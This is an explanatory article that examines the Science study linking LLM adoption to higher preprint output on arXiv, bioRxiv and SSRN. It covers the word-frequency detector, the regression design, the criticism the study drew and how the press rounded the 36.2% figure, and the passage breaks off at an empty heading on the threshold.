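# The finding that preprint authors who adopt large language models post about a third more papers

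## The study and the figure of one third

*Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in *Science* in December 2025, examines how researchers' output changes once they start writing with artificial intelligence (AI). Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the abstracts of papers for signs of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Authors whose abstracts began to show such signs then posted more papers, relative to similar authors whose abstracts showed none. The increase was 36.2% on the website arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on the Social Science Research Network (SSRN). The team also found that complex, professional-sounding prose is no longer a sign of a better paper when an LLM helped to write it. Papers in more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of an LLM, but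 less likely if they were LLM-assisted.

Four of the six authors work at Cornell University. Keigo Kusumegi and Xinyu Yang, who contributed equally, are doctoral students there. Yian Yin is an assistant professor of information science, and Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, is a professor of physics and information science. The other two, Mathijs de Vaan and Toby Stuart, are at the Haas School of Business in Berkeley. *Science* published the study as a four-page policy article, with most of the method in a long supplement.

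### Preprint servers

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before, or without, peer review, in which a journal or conference asks outside experts to read a manuscript and advise on whether to accept it. Peer review can take months. Preprint moderators check submissions, but they don't referee the proofs, data or reasoning. Gizmodo's *Despair-Inducing Analysis Shows AI Eroding the Reliability of Science Publishing* (2026) describes arXiv's check as "a quick once-over". arXiv has since added a one-year ban for authors who submit obviously unchecked LLM text, as The Next Web reported in 2026, but the ban targets blatant carelessness and doesn't replace peer review.

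The three servers in the study serve different communities, and each is the largest of its kind. arXiv began in 1991 and covers physics, mathematics, computer science and some neighbouring fields, such as statistics and economics. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory set up bioRxiv in 2013 for the life sciences, where large teams are the norm. SSRN began in 1994 and hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities, and many of its authors write alone.

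| | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints collected | 1.2 million | 221,000 | 676,000 |
| Authors followed | 302,474 | 183,255 | 19,621 |
| Average papers per author in 2022 | 2.38 | 1.65 | 1.83 |
| Estimated increase after adoption | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |

### The data and when they end

The collection totals about 2.1 million preprints, posted from January 2018 to June 2024. The estimates of output are based on considerably fewer.

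For arXiv, the team left out every paper in five core AI categories (computer vision, machine learning, artificial intelligence, information retrieval, and computation and language), because those fields were growing so fast that their growth could be mistaken for an effect of LLMs. This reduced the set from 1.2 million papers to 859,000. SSRN offers no official download, so the team rebuilt its holdings from OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work. They found a recent surge of papers from outside the social sciences, probably the result of SSRN's partnerships with journals such as *The Lancet*, and kept only the papers that authors had submitted to SSRN directly, which left 394,000. SSRN's percentage, the largest of the three, is therefore based on by far the smallest group of authors.

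The team also followed only authors with at least four papers between 2018 and 2021, and counted how many papers each posted per month from January 2022 to June 2024. All of them were therefore publishing before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The estimate excludes first-time authors who use a chatbot to produce a paper from almost nothing, although much of the worry about AI "slop" is about them.

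The data end in June 2024, before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and of the agents that now search literature, write code and run analyses for researchers. Kusumegi and colleagues expected later systems to have far larger effects than the ones they measured. Their data cannot test that forecast, but use has spread. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined the full texts of open-access biomedical papers and found an excess of LLM-associated vocabulary in 89% of them by the end of 2025. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, reported that the share of arXiv math preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

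Those two measures differ from each other and from the one in *Science*, which used only abstracts, so they don't form a single trend line. But they suggest that the study would be hard to repeat today, because it needs a large group of authors who never show signs of using an LLM, and few such authors can be left, at least in biomedicine.

### From 36.2% to "33 percent"

The *Science* paper estimates a 36.2% increase in papers on arXiv. Cornell's press release, *AI gives scientists a boost* (2025), rounded this to "about one-third more papers" and put the increase on the other two servers at more than 50%. News outlets repeated the rounded figure. Min's Euronews article of 31 December, *Scientists are publishing more than ever with AI*, used nearly the same words as the release.

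In January 2026, Ross Andersen wrote in *The Atlantic* that authors who seemed to use LLMs posted "about 33 percent more papers than researchers who didn't". The article, *Science Is Drowning in AI Slop*, was out by 22 January, when the librarian Price (2026) excerpted it on the library-news site infoDOCKET. Andersen's figure is probably the release's "one-third" converted back to a percentage, since 36.2 does not round to 33. The difference of three percentage points matters little, because reasonable changes of method move the estimate by more than that. But "33 percent" sounds more exact than "about a third", which shows that the estimate is rough. Gizmodo then repeated the 33 percent figure from *The Atlantic* without the "about".

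Other coverage quoted the top of the range instead. Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science* cited a productivity gain of "as much as 89.3%" as one reason a machine-learning conference had received more than twice as many submissions as the year before. The study does report that figure, but for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions who post on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. Computer scientists would appear in the arXiv sample, which excludes machine learning, and the estimate there for the corresponding group of authors is 43.0%.

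The *Financial Times* report of 1 February 2026 covers a related subject, the restrictions that AI conferences were placing on LLM use. MEXC's *Researchers say AI “slop” is distorting science, push for mandatory disclosure* (2026), a reposted summary from the same day, includes a Stanford estimate that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of LLM use, and an estimate by the text-analysis company Pangram that AI had produced more than half the content of 9% of the papers submitted to one conference. These estimates measure how common LLM text is, not how many more papers LLM users post.

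### What the figure measures

Kusumegi and colleagues estimated how adopters' monthly output changed after their first LLM-assisted paper, compared with the change in non-adopters' output over the same time. Gizmodo's report that the number of papers from LLM users "was 33 percent higher" shows the most common misreading, that LLM users posted a third more papers than non-users.

Suppose, for example, that future adopters post four papers a year and everyone else posts two. If the adopters rise to about five and a half while the others stay at two, the estimate is 36%, although adopters now post well over twice as much as the rest. If the adopters had instead started at one paper a year and risen to 1.36, the estimate would also be 36%, but they would still post less than everyone else. The estimate would be the same again if the adopters' output stayed the same and everyone else's fell by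 about 27%. A raw gap between the groups would be a poor guide to the effect of LLMs in any case, because the detector has more chances to flag authors who post a lot.

The figure of one third covers only authors who adopted language models, and a paper with five authors counts once for each of them, so it does not mean that arXiv grew by a third. When the team reran the comparison with a simpler linear model, it estimated that adopters posted 0.83 more papers a year on arXiv, 0.66 on bioRxiv and 0.55 on SSRN, a modest increase for authors who had been averaging about two. The team warned that paper counts fit that model's assumptions badly, but the estimates give a sense of scale.

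The study also uses "adopter" loosely. A single LLM-assisted paper is enough to make an author an adopter. A paper counts as LLM-assisted if it appeared after December 2022 and a detector based on word frequencies estimates that an LLM wrote or rewrote more than a tenth of the sentences in the abstract. From then on the study treats the author as an LLM user. It does the same with every co-author, including one who has never used ChatGPT but whose colleague used it to tidy the abstract. The team acknowledged this problem with co-authors and looked separately at fields where papers most often have a single author. The increase there was still 25.1%, though this is well below the main arXiv estimate.

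The detector also misses some LLM users. Someone who has an LLM write all their code, or who drafts with one and then edits heavily, may leave no trace in an abstract and so be counted as a non-adopter. The study therefore compares authors whom the detector flagged at least once with authors whom it never flagged. This comparison doesn't measure how much more heavy users post, and it doesn't support the idea, which Gizmodo's account encourages, that the flagged authors were generating whole papers.

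All three percentages refer to the number of preprints an author posted in a month. Researchers often use "publish" for posting a preprint, as Cornell's release did, but most readers will take it to mean acceptance by a journal. The study considers whether a preprint later passed peer review only in its separate analysis of writing. It doesn't estimate how many more peer-reviewed papers adopters produced, so the increase in journal articles could be anywhere from almost nothing to a third.

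AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) refers to speed in its title, but nobody measured how long the papers took to write. Authors might post more because each manuscript takes them less time, but they might also be joining more teams, splitting their results into smaller papers, or posting drafts they would previously have kept to themselves. A monthly count of papers can't distinguish between these explanations.

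The researchers do not claim to have shown that LLMs caused the increase. In their own posted version of the article, Kusumegi and colleagues write that "we do not provide causal identification". Their wording in *Science* is slightly softer, calling the assumptions behind a causal reading "difficult to satisfy". People chose whether and when to adopt LLMs, and early adopters may have been those who already had several manuscripts under way. Cornell still described an "AI-powered productivity bump" in its release, but cautioned further down that the findings are only observational and said the team hoped to run an experiment that randomly assigns who gets to use an LLM.

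In May 2026, the economists Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet raised a more specific objection in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. They argued that dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper can create an apparent increase in output even if LLMs have no effect. *PNAS* has since published their critique, according to RITM, Renault's research centre at Université Paris-Saclay. In August, the original team responded with new tests in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that the distortion is real but estimated that it is too small to explain their result. They also narrowed their claim to the "existence and direction" of a positive association between LLM use and output, "not a specific magnitude".

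## How the study detects LLM-written abstracts

The *Science* study can count an author as an adopter because of the words in a single abstract. ChatGPT and similar models use certain words, such as "delve", "showcasing" and "underscores", far more often than researchers did before 2023. One such word is weak evidence, because people wrote "delve" long before ChatGPT. But a detector can compare all the words in an abstract with typical word use in human and LLM writing, and find which mixture of the two fits best. Kusumegi and colleagues used this method to estimate alpha (α), the share of each abstract's sentences that an LLM had written or rewritten.

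### Where the method comes from

Weixin Liang's group at Stanford developed the formula to measure LLM text in whole collections of papers. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues applied it to 1.1 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and the Nature journals. They estimated that by September 2024 an LLM had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts on arXiv, compared with 7.7% in mathematics. To test the method, they mixed human and LLM-modified sentences in known proportions, with the LLM share ranging from 0% to 25%, and the estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. Each test used 30,000 sentences, while an abstract has perhaps eight, so the tests don't show how accurate the method is on a single abstract.

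Another method needs no LLM-written text for comparison. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea of excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared this forecast with the word's frequency in biomedical abstracts. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The more common word "potential" appeared in an extra 4.5% of all abstracts, so at least that many had probably passed through an LLM. The team raised this minimum to 11% by combining 222 rarer words.

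Excess vocabulary can be used to estimate LLM use across a collection of papers, but not to identify which papers an LLM helped to write. Kusumegi and colleagues needed to sort individual authors into adopters and non-adopters, so they applied Liang's formula to one abstract at a time. As Kobak and colleagues had pointed out, this approach requires guessing which models researchers use and what they ask them to do. The guess can greatly affect the estimate. Two teams that used this general approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 arrived at 35% and 18%.

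### Calculating alpha

For each preprint server, the team randomly selected 2,000 papers from every month between January and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They then had GPT-3.5, a model from the family behind the first ChatGPT, rewrite the abstracts. Both versions of an abstract describe the same research, so differences between them should reflect style rather than subject.

For each word, the team then calculated the share of human sentences that contain it (p) and the share of rewritten sentences that contain it (q). These shares give two probabilities for any new sentence X:

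- P(X) is the probability of that set of words if a person wrote the sentence. It is the product of p for every word in the sentence and 1 − p for every word in the vocabulary that the sentence lacks.
- Q(X) is the probability of the same words if an LLM rewrote the sentence. The calculation is identical, with q in place of p.

If "showcasing" appears in one human sentence in 10,000 and one rewritten sentence in 500, its presence alone makes a sentence 20 times more likely under Q than under P. The absence of each word that LLMs favour is slight evidence for P, so plain sentences are usually classified as human. The calculation ignores word order and treats words as independent, but the words LLMs favour tend to appear together, so the probabilities are rough.

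Alpha is the value between 0 and 1 that maximises this sum over the sentences X₁, X₂, … of the abstract:

Σ log((1 − α) P(Xᵢ) + α Q(Xᵢ))

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability of a sentence if an LLM wrote a share α of the sentences and a person wrote the rest. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the formula gives the α that makes the whole abstract most probable.

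In an invented example, an abstract has eight sentences. One is 20 times as likely under Q as under P, and the other seven are half as likely. Dividing each sentence's likelihood by its probability under P doesn't change which α maximizes the total, and it leaves a log-likelihood of log(1 + 19α) + 7 log(1 − 0.5α). The first term rises with α and the second falls. Their sum peaks where the slopes cancel, at 19/(1 + 19α) = 3.5/(1 − 0.5α), which gives an α of about 0.20.

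| Telltale sentences out of eight | Alpha | Probability of the abstract at this alpha, compared with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the same |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.3 times higher |
| 2 | 0.46 | about 20 times higher |

The study's threshold is 0.1, so one telltale sentence is enough to classify this paper as LLM-assisted. A sentence only seven times more likely under Q would also have been enough. But the evidence in the one-sentence case is weak. The last column shows that the abstract is only 2.3 times as probable with some LLM text as with none. The study applies this threshold to the size of the estimate without considering how certain it is.

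Chance resemblances to LLM prose largely average out over thousands of sentences, but not within a single abstract. Since alpha can't fall below zero, chance can only raise the score of a fully human abstract. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, considered single abstracts too short to provide much evidence. Their model produces a probability for each paper, but they chose not to release those probabilities because they had calibrated the model for whole populations of papers.

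### The threshold of 0.1

There is no accepted cutoff for alpha. When Kusumegi and colleagues plotted the alphas of abstracts posted after ChatGPT's release, they saw two groups, one near zero and one well above it. They set the cutoff at one standard deviation below the mean of the higher group, or roughly 0.1. The same rule gave 0.15 for submissions to a machine-learning conference that they analysed separately.

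They also compared the alphas of papers from 2022 with those of later papers. Scores below about 0.1 had become rarer and scores above it more common, which is a sensible reason to set the threshold there. But abstracts scoring right at the threshold were as common before ChatGPT as after. If people's own writing had stayed the same, an abstract with an alpha of exactly 0.1 would be no more likely to be LLM-assisted than a randomly chosen paper from the same period, and the evidence of LLM use would get stronger only as alpha rose above 0.1.

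A higher threshold would flag fewer human-written abstracts but miss more authors who used an LLM lightly. Raising it to 0.5 also reduces the estimated increase in output on arXiv from 36.2% to 20.1%.

### Comparisons with other detectors

Nobody has a list of which abstracts from 2023 and 2024 an LLM helped write, so the team checked alpha against other measures. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

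| Alpha compared with | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 0.64 | – | – |
| The Biber detector | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Alpha trained on an older GPT-3.5 model | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Alpha trained on LLaMA-2 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Alpha of the paper's introduction | 0.59 | 0.45 | – |

The most reassuring check compares the study's detector with GPTZero on about 21,000 arXiv papers. GPTZero is a neural network with its own training data, and it estimates the probability that AI wrote a text, which differs slightly from what the study's detector estimates. Papers above the alpha threshold were 12 times as likely as the rest to get a GPTZero probability above one half. The two detectors clearly pick up much of the same thing. But their agreement can't establish how often either is wrong, because both could mistake the same kind of human prose for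 an LLM's.

The Biber detector combines many features of language, and it agrees with alpha much less. On bioRxiv the two are barely correlated. The team suggests that the Biber detector flags only the most heavily LLM-written texts. In support, they mixed human and LLM text in known proportions and found that both Biber and GPTZero classified samples with little LLM text as fully human. This plausibly explains some of the disagreement, but a correlation of 0.15 could also reflect many errors by either detector.

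The team next replaced the model that rewrites the abstracts, first with an older version of GPT-3.5 and then with Meta's LLaMA-2. The rankings of papers remained fairly similar, which suggests that alpha responds to writing patterns that several LLMs share. But the scores shifted, and the team had to raise the threshold to 0.3 to get comparable groups. So an alpha of 0.1 doesn't literally mean that an LLM wrote a tenth of an abstract. All these versions use the same formula, so comparing them can't reveal a fault in it.

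The study compares abstracts with introductions to test whether a high alpha is just a fluke of a short text. If it were, an abstract's alpha would not help predict the introduction's, but it does somewhat. Introductions had lower alphas on average, probably because authors use LLMs more often for abstracts. However, an author whose natural style resembles ChatGPT's would score high in both places, so this check can't rule out that kind of false positive.

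None of these comparisons measures false alarms directly, which is best done by running the detector on papers written before LLMs were in wide use. Liang and colleagues ran it on papers from November 2022 and got alphas of 2.4% to 3.4% in the four groups they reported, where the true figure should have been about zero. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, repeated the test on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. The method returned 1.9% for ordinary research papers but 13.1% for review, survey and position papers. The commercial detector Pangram flagged none of the papers it was given.

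Elazar and Antoniak used a version of the method that counts only adjectives, and they measured groups of papers, so their rates don't carry over directly to the *Science* study. Still, the gap between 1.9% and 13.1% is reason to think that false alarms depend on the kind of paper. An author who writes many surveys may look like an adopter for that reason alone. Prolific authors are also more likely to have at least one false alarm, which is the central issue in the dispute over how to date adoption.

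### Missed users and miscounted co-authors

In their 2026 paper, Kobak, Lena Holzwarth and Rita González-Márquez estimated that 9% of biomedical abstracts from 2023 showed signs of an LLM, compared with 19% of full papers. For 2024, the figures were 31% and 52%. These are mostly journal articles rather than preprints, but if the pattern was similar on bioRxiv, a detector that checks only abstracts would have missed a large share of LLM-assisted papers during the study period. Many authors in the comparison group would then have used LLMs themselves.

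The method probably misses LLM use unevenly as well. Kobak and colleagues suggested that native English speakers may use LLMs just as often as others but be better at noticing and deleting the unnatural words. False positives could also depend on language background. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), a study of abstracts on arXiv and medRxiv, lists non-native English, translation and disciplinary style among the possible sources of features attributed to LLMs. Its authors advise against using their findings to screen individual papers.

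It is also unclear how well GPT-3.5's rewrites represent real use. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked colleagues and students which prompts they used to improve their writing, and turned the answers into ten typical requests, such as to polish a text or improve its coherence. They ran these requests on GPT-3.5 because they reasoned that most authors in the period they studied, which ended in 2024, would have used it. This supports the *Science* study's choice of model, at least for 2023. But real papers tend to mix untouched passages with improved ones, and Miletić and Falk note that such mixed text is still hard to detect.

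Counting every co-author as a user adds a different kind of error. Kusumegi and colleagues used an LLM, Gemini 2.5, to read the author contribution statements in 53,428 bioRxiv papers. On papers with ten authors, an average of 5.76 had contributed to the writing. Flagging one such paper's abstract would therefore count about four people who wrote none of the paper as adopters, along with any writers who had not used an LLM. First and last authors are a safer guess because 84% of them reported a leading role in the writing, compared with 20% of the others.

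### Changing marker words

A detector trained on one model's output becomes outdated as models and authors change. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tracked 14,484 words across 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words surged, among them "establish" and "underscore", while 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen". Another 71 rose and then dropped. The best known of these, "delve", was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, by which time newer models used it less and many authors had learned to delete it.

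New LLM writing habits replace old ones. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that some LLMs tend to use "via" in the titles they write, and that the word has become more common in real arXiv titles since 2025. Because this tendency varies between models, a single set of GPT-3.5 rewrites can't represent every model.

Marker words, the words typical of LLMs, are also becoming a weaker sign of LLM use. Saad and Ting estimated that they were 3.5 times as common in LLM-assisted astronomy papers as in unassisted ones in early 2023, but only 1.5 times as common by 2026. A detector calibrated to the original ratio will wrongly register this change as a fall in LLM use.

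This is a smaller problem for the *Science* study than for anyone who wants to repeat it. Its data stop in June 2024, around the time use of "delve" began to fall, and for most of that period GPT-3.5 was a reasonable stand-in for the models researchers were using. The same detector would probably miss much of the LLM-assisted writing in papers from 2026.

### How common LLM-assisted writing is now

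| Source | Papers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Elazar and Antoniak, using alpha | Computer science abstracts, 2025, excluding reviews | 18.9% |
| Elazar and Antoniak, using Pangram | The same field, from a smaller sample | 23.3% |
| Kobak | Biomedical abstracts, December 2025 | 68% |
| Kobak | Full biomedical papers, December 2025 | 89% |
| Saad and Ting | Full astronomy papers, 2025 | 54% to 80% |
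| Saad and Ting | Full astronomy papers, first half of 2026 | 87% |

The table's low and high figures count different kinds of LLM use, so they don't show that biologists and astronomers use LLMs far more than computer scientists. The low figures come from methods that look for text an LLM generated or substantially changed. The high ones also include papers in which an author only ran one section through a chatbot to fix the grammar.

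Saad and Ting explain that even careful estimates of the share of LLM-assisted papers have a wide range because they depend on how often the marker words would appear today if LLMs did not exist. Nobody has been able to observe that since November 2022, so every estimate needs a model of it. They tried three models on astronomy papers from 2025. If the slow rise of these words before 2020 continued, 54% of the papers were LLM-assisted. If it stopped in 2020, 80% were. Tying the trend to neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift" gives a result in between. Saad and Ting preferred the first assumption because nothing in the earlier record suggests that the rise was about to stop.

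To help identify what LLM-assisted writing looks like, the study used 392 papers whose authors had disclosed using a language model. These are better examples than text rewritten by a model for research because they come from real authors, but authors who disclose may not be typical. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers contained such a disclosure. If authors who disclose use twice as many marker words as those who use a model without disclosing it, the estimate for 2025 rises by another 22 percentage points.

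The astronomy paper also gives a reason to be cautious about the 89% figure for biomedicine. Kobak's method checks whether a paper contains any of a set of marker words, and a longer paper has more chances to contain one. When Saad and Ting applied the method to astronomy papers using neutral words such as "galaxy", which LLMs wouldn't be expected to favour, they got an estimate that 51% were LLM-assisted. The typical paper had grown from about 4,500 words to 6,400 in ten years. This problem affects abstracts much less, so the 68% is probably the safer of the two biomedical figures. Saad and Ting's own method accounts for length and still gives 87% for early 2026, so high estimates for full papers don't depend on this flaw.

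In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026), a blogger and editor at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, objected that language was changing long before AI and asked for a comparison of two earlier periods. The objection is only partly fair to the astronomers, whose preferred estimate allows for the earlier drift. Kobak and colleagues had already made a comparison of this kind for biomedicine. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share of abstracts by more than one percentage point. The pandemic then brought many new nouns, such as "coronavirus", but the words that exceeded their expected share in 2024 were nearly all style words, mostly verbs, a change unlike any that ordinary drift had produced.

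Kusumegi and colleagues' detector also assumes that human writing stays the same, because P comes from abstracts written in 2022 and never changes. The astronomers' highest estimate came from a similar assumption, that drift had stopped. Keeping P fixed probably did little harm over the 18 months to June 2024. If the study were repeated today, the sample of human writing would be four years old, and some authors would have picked up an LLM's vocabulary just from reading other people's papers.

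## How the increase in output was calculated

Once the detector had scored the abstracts, Kusumegi and colleagues needed only paper counts for the rest of the calculation. They compared the change in adopters' monthly counts with the change in non-adopters' counts.

### One author's path through the study

A hypothetical physicist who posted six papers on arXiv between 2018 and 2021 qualifies for the study, which requires at least four in those years. The study then counts her papers in each of the 30 months from January 2022 to June 2024. She posts four in the first 20 months. In September 2023 she posts one whose abstract has an alpha of 0.2, above the threshold of 0.1, so that month becomes her adoption date. She posts three more by June 2024, and the detector flags none of them. The study still counts those nine months as after adoption, because it assumes that authors who start using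 an LLM keep using it.

Her output rose from 0.20 papers a month before September to 0.33 after it, an increase of 67%. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so the study compares adopters with authors who had no flagged paper by June 2024. These non-adopters have no adoption date to divide their months into before and after, so the team drew a random month for each between January 2023 and June 2024.

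Suppose that a mathematician who never had a flagged paper also draws September 2023. He posted five papers in the 20 months before it and two in the nine months after, so his output fell by 11%, from 0.25 to 0.22 papers a month. Her output is 1.67 times its earlier level, and his is 0.89 times. Dividing 1.67 by 0.89 gives 1.88, an estimated increase of 88%. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group after an event with the change in a comparison group over the same period.

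An estimate from a single pair of authors is too noisy to be useful. If the physicist had posted two papers after September instead of three, the estimate would have been 25%. The study averages over many thousands of authors, which removes most of this noise.

### Who is in the comparison

The article compares adopters with "similar non-adopters", but the supplement doesn't mention matching the two groups by field, country, seniority or earlier output. The groups are similar in that everyone in them met the four-paper requirement.

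The study's definition of a non-adopter also raises the estimate by lowering the comparison group's output. An author who left research in early 2023 posted nothing that the detector could flag, so the study counts that person as a non-adopter whose output fell to zero. Authors who kept posting had many more chances to be counted as adopters.

The supplement's description of the data lists 505,350 authors, but its results on output cover 168,553, of whom 109,965 posted on arXiv, 43,218 on bioRxiv and 15,370 on SSRN. Authors who posted nothing during the 30 months would drop out, because a count that is always zero gives the model no information. The supplement doesn't show whether this explains the missing two thirds. Renault and colleagues, who reran the team's code, simulated 100,000 authors to match the size of the arXiv data, which is consistent with the smaller count.

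Working out which papers belong to the same person is also difficult. On arXiv, the study treats each combination of first name, last name and suffix as one author. But 24.5% of arXiv's author records have only initials for the first name, compared with less than 2% on the other two servers. The study could therefore count several physicists called J. Wang as one very productive author, who would easily meet the four-paper requirement and have many chances to be flagged.

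To check this, the team kept only authors with full names and used OpenAlex's author identities. The increase remained but was smaller. The team's explanation is that OpenAlex probably still merges some people who share a full name. Another possibility is that merged authors had inflated the main estimate.

### The regression

With authors adopting in 18 different months, the team used a regression to combine all the comparisons. In simplified form, the model is:

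log E(yᵢₜ) = aᵢ + mₜ + b Postᵢₜ + γ (Postᵢₜ × Adopterᵢ)

- yᵢₜ is the number of preprints that author i posted in month t, and E(yᵢₜ) is the number the model expects.
- aᵢ is the author fixed effect, a separate constant for each author. It absorbs lasting differences, such as one author always posting three times as much as another.
- mₜ is the month fixed effect, a constant for each calendar month. It absorbs changes that affect everyone, such as a quiet August.
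- Postᵢₜ is 1 in the months after the author's adoption date or random month, and 0 before it.
- Adopterᵢ is 1 for adopters and 0 for non-adopters.
- b is the change after that date that both groups share.
- γ (gamma) is the extra change among adopters, which is the result the study is after.

The model is a Poisson regression, a standard choice for counts such as 0, 1 or 2. An author who posts two papers a year posts none in most months, and an ordinary regression fits such data badly because it suits quantities that vary smoothly. A Poisson regression also estimates proportional changes, so an increase of a third means one extra paper a year for someone who posts three and four for someone who posts twelve.

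The logarithm makes the effects proportional. Leaving aside the month effects, expected output after the event month is exp(b) times its earlier level for a non-adopter and exp(b + γ) times its earlier level for an adopter. Dividing the second factor by the first gives exp(γ), so the proportional increase is exp(γ) − 1. This is the same calculation as dividing 1.67 by 0.89 for the physicist and the mathematician.

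The design is "stacked" because it groups authors by event month before the regression pools them. For example, everyone who adopted in September 2023 goes into a group with the non-adopters who were randomly assigned that month. Without this step, the regression could use people who adopted in January 2023 as part of the comparison group for people who adopted a year later, which would distort the result if the early adopters' output was still changing.

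The published graph comes from an event study, a more detailed version of the model. It replaces γ with a separate estimate for each month before and after adoption, measured against the month just before adoption. If adopters were already pulling ahead of other authors before they adopted, the graph should show it. The estimates for later months depend on fewer people, because someone who adopted in January 2023 has 17 months of data after adoption and someone who adopted in June 2024 has none.

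### Why the adoption month is left out

An author's adoption month is the month of their first flagged paper, so it always includes at least one paper. Authors in the arXiv sample averaged 2.38 papers in 2022, or about 0.2 a month, so a single paper makes the adoption month about five times as productive as usual. The team left that month out of the main estimate because including it would create an increase simply from how adoption is defined.

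The published graph also leaves out the month. When Renault and colleagues reran the team's code with the month included, output jumped sharply in that month. Kusumegi and colleagues later put the jump at about 1.7 on the logarithmic scale, which means output was about 5.5 times the level of earlier months. Dropping the month removes this spike but not any distortion that the dating rule causes in the surrounding months, which is what Renault and colleagues criticize.

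### The results in percentages and in papers

The team's simpler linear model gives the increase as extra papers per year. Dividing that figure by the average for 2022 gives a rough percentage to compare with the published one.

| | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 109,965 | 43,218 | 15,370 |
| Published increase | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Extra papers per year, linear model | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
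| Average papers in 2022 | 2.38 | 1.65 | 1.83 |
| Extra papers as a share of that average | 35% | 40% | 30% |

On arXiv the two models give nearly the same estimate. On bioRxiv the linear estimate is 13 percentage points lower, and on SSRN it is half the published figure. SSRN has the largest increase of the three servers in the Poisson model and the smallest in the linear one.

The linear percentages may be too high. The 2022 averages cover everyone in the sample, but prolific authors are more likely to be flagged, so adopters probably started from a higher average. The same number of extra papers would then be a smaller percentage of their earlier output.

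Part of the gap could come from the way each model uses the comparison group. Suppose adopters go from 2 papers a year to 2.2, while non-adopters fall from 1 to 0.7. A linear model subtracts one change from the other, which gives adopters a relative gain of 0.5 papers, or 25% of their starting output. A Poisson model compares the ratios of new to old output, and dividing 1.1 by 0.7 gives an increase of 57%. Both calculations are correct, although adopters' own output rose by only 10%.

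The article and supplement don't give each group's average output before and after adoption, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from non-adopters posting less. The team's 2026 reply reports that arXiv authors with a flagged paper in 2023 posted about 17% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. That figure doesn't use a comparison group and is about half of the published 36.2%. The difference could come from falling output among non-adopters, from the way the study dates adoption, or from other differences between the two calculations.

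Sampling error is a minor concern for arXiv. When the team split the arXiv authors into a more and a less experienced half, the 95% margins of error were about 2 and 3 percentage points. For SSRN they were about 9 and 12 points. These margins cover only chance variation in which authors were in the data, not errors in detection or in the choice of comparison group.

### Is the arXiv increase 36% or 44%?

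*Science* reports the 36.2% as an estimated coefficient, and the supplement's tables print it as 0.362. A Poisson regression coefficient, γ, has to be converted into a percentage increase using exp(γ) − 1. If γ is 0.362, the increase is about 44%, and the increases on bioRxiv and SSRN would be 70% and 82%. If the team had already converted the numbers, 36.2% is correct and γ is about 0.31.

The supplement's equation leaves out the logarithm, so it doesn't settle how the increase was calculated. Read literally, it would mean that adopters posted 0.362 more papers a month, or more than four a year. That can't be right, because the linear model gives 0.83.

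Two details suggest that nobody converted the numbers from the logarithmic scale to percentages. The table comparing more and less experienced authors gives its estimates in the same form, with standard errors beside them, as regression software does before any conversion. Renault and colleagues also rebuilt the arXiv analysis from public data and got an average of 0.36 on the logarithmic scale. This closely matches the published figure, but the match could be a coincidence because they had to train their own version of the detector and averaged the monthly estimates.

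Their graph of the restored adoption month also seems to show unconverted coefficients under a percentage label. Its vertical axis is labeled as percentage change but runs from 0 to 2. A jump of about 1.7 on the logarithmic scale fits on that axis, but the converted figure, an increase of about 450%, or 4.5, would be far off the top.

However, the caption in *Science* states that monthly preprints "increased by 36.2%", which a reader would take as a figure already converted from the logarithmic scale. In the version of the article they posted themselves, Kusumegi and colleagues call the same numbers "effect sizes", which could mean converted or unconverted figures. In their reply to Renault and colleagues, they give some results in percentages and others on the logarithmic scale, but don't explain how they obtained the 36.2%.

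The evidence leans towards the reported numbers being unconverted coefficients, but neither the article, the comment nor the reply settles the question. Running the team's public code and comparing its raw output with 0.362 should settle it. If the numbers are unconverted, the study understates the increases it estimated, and the gap between the Poisson and linear results on SSRN becomes much wider, at 82% against 30%. The conversion can't change whether the estimate is positive, but it also matters when comparing the study with its critics' tests, which report logarithmic coefficients.

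### Changing the threshold

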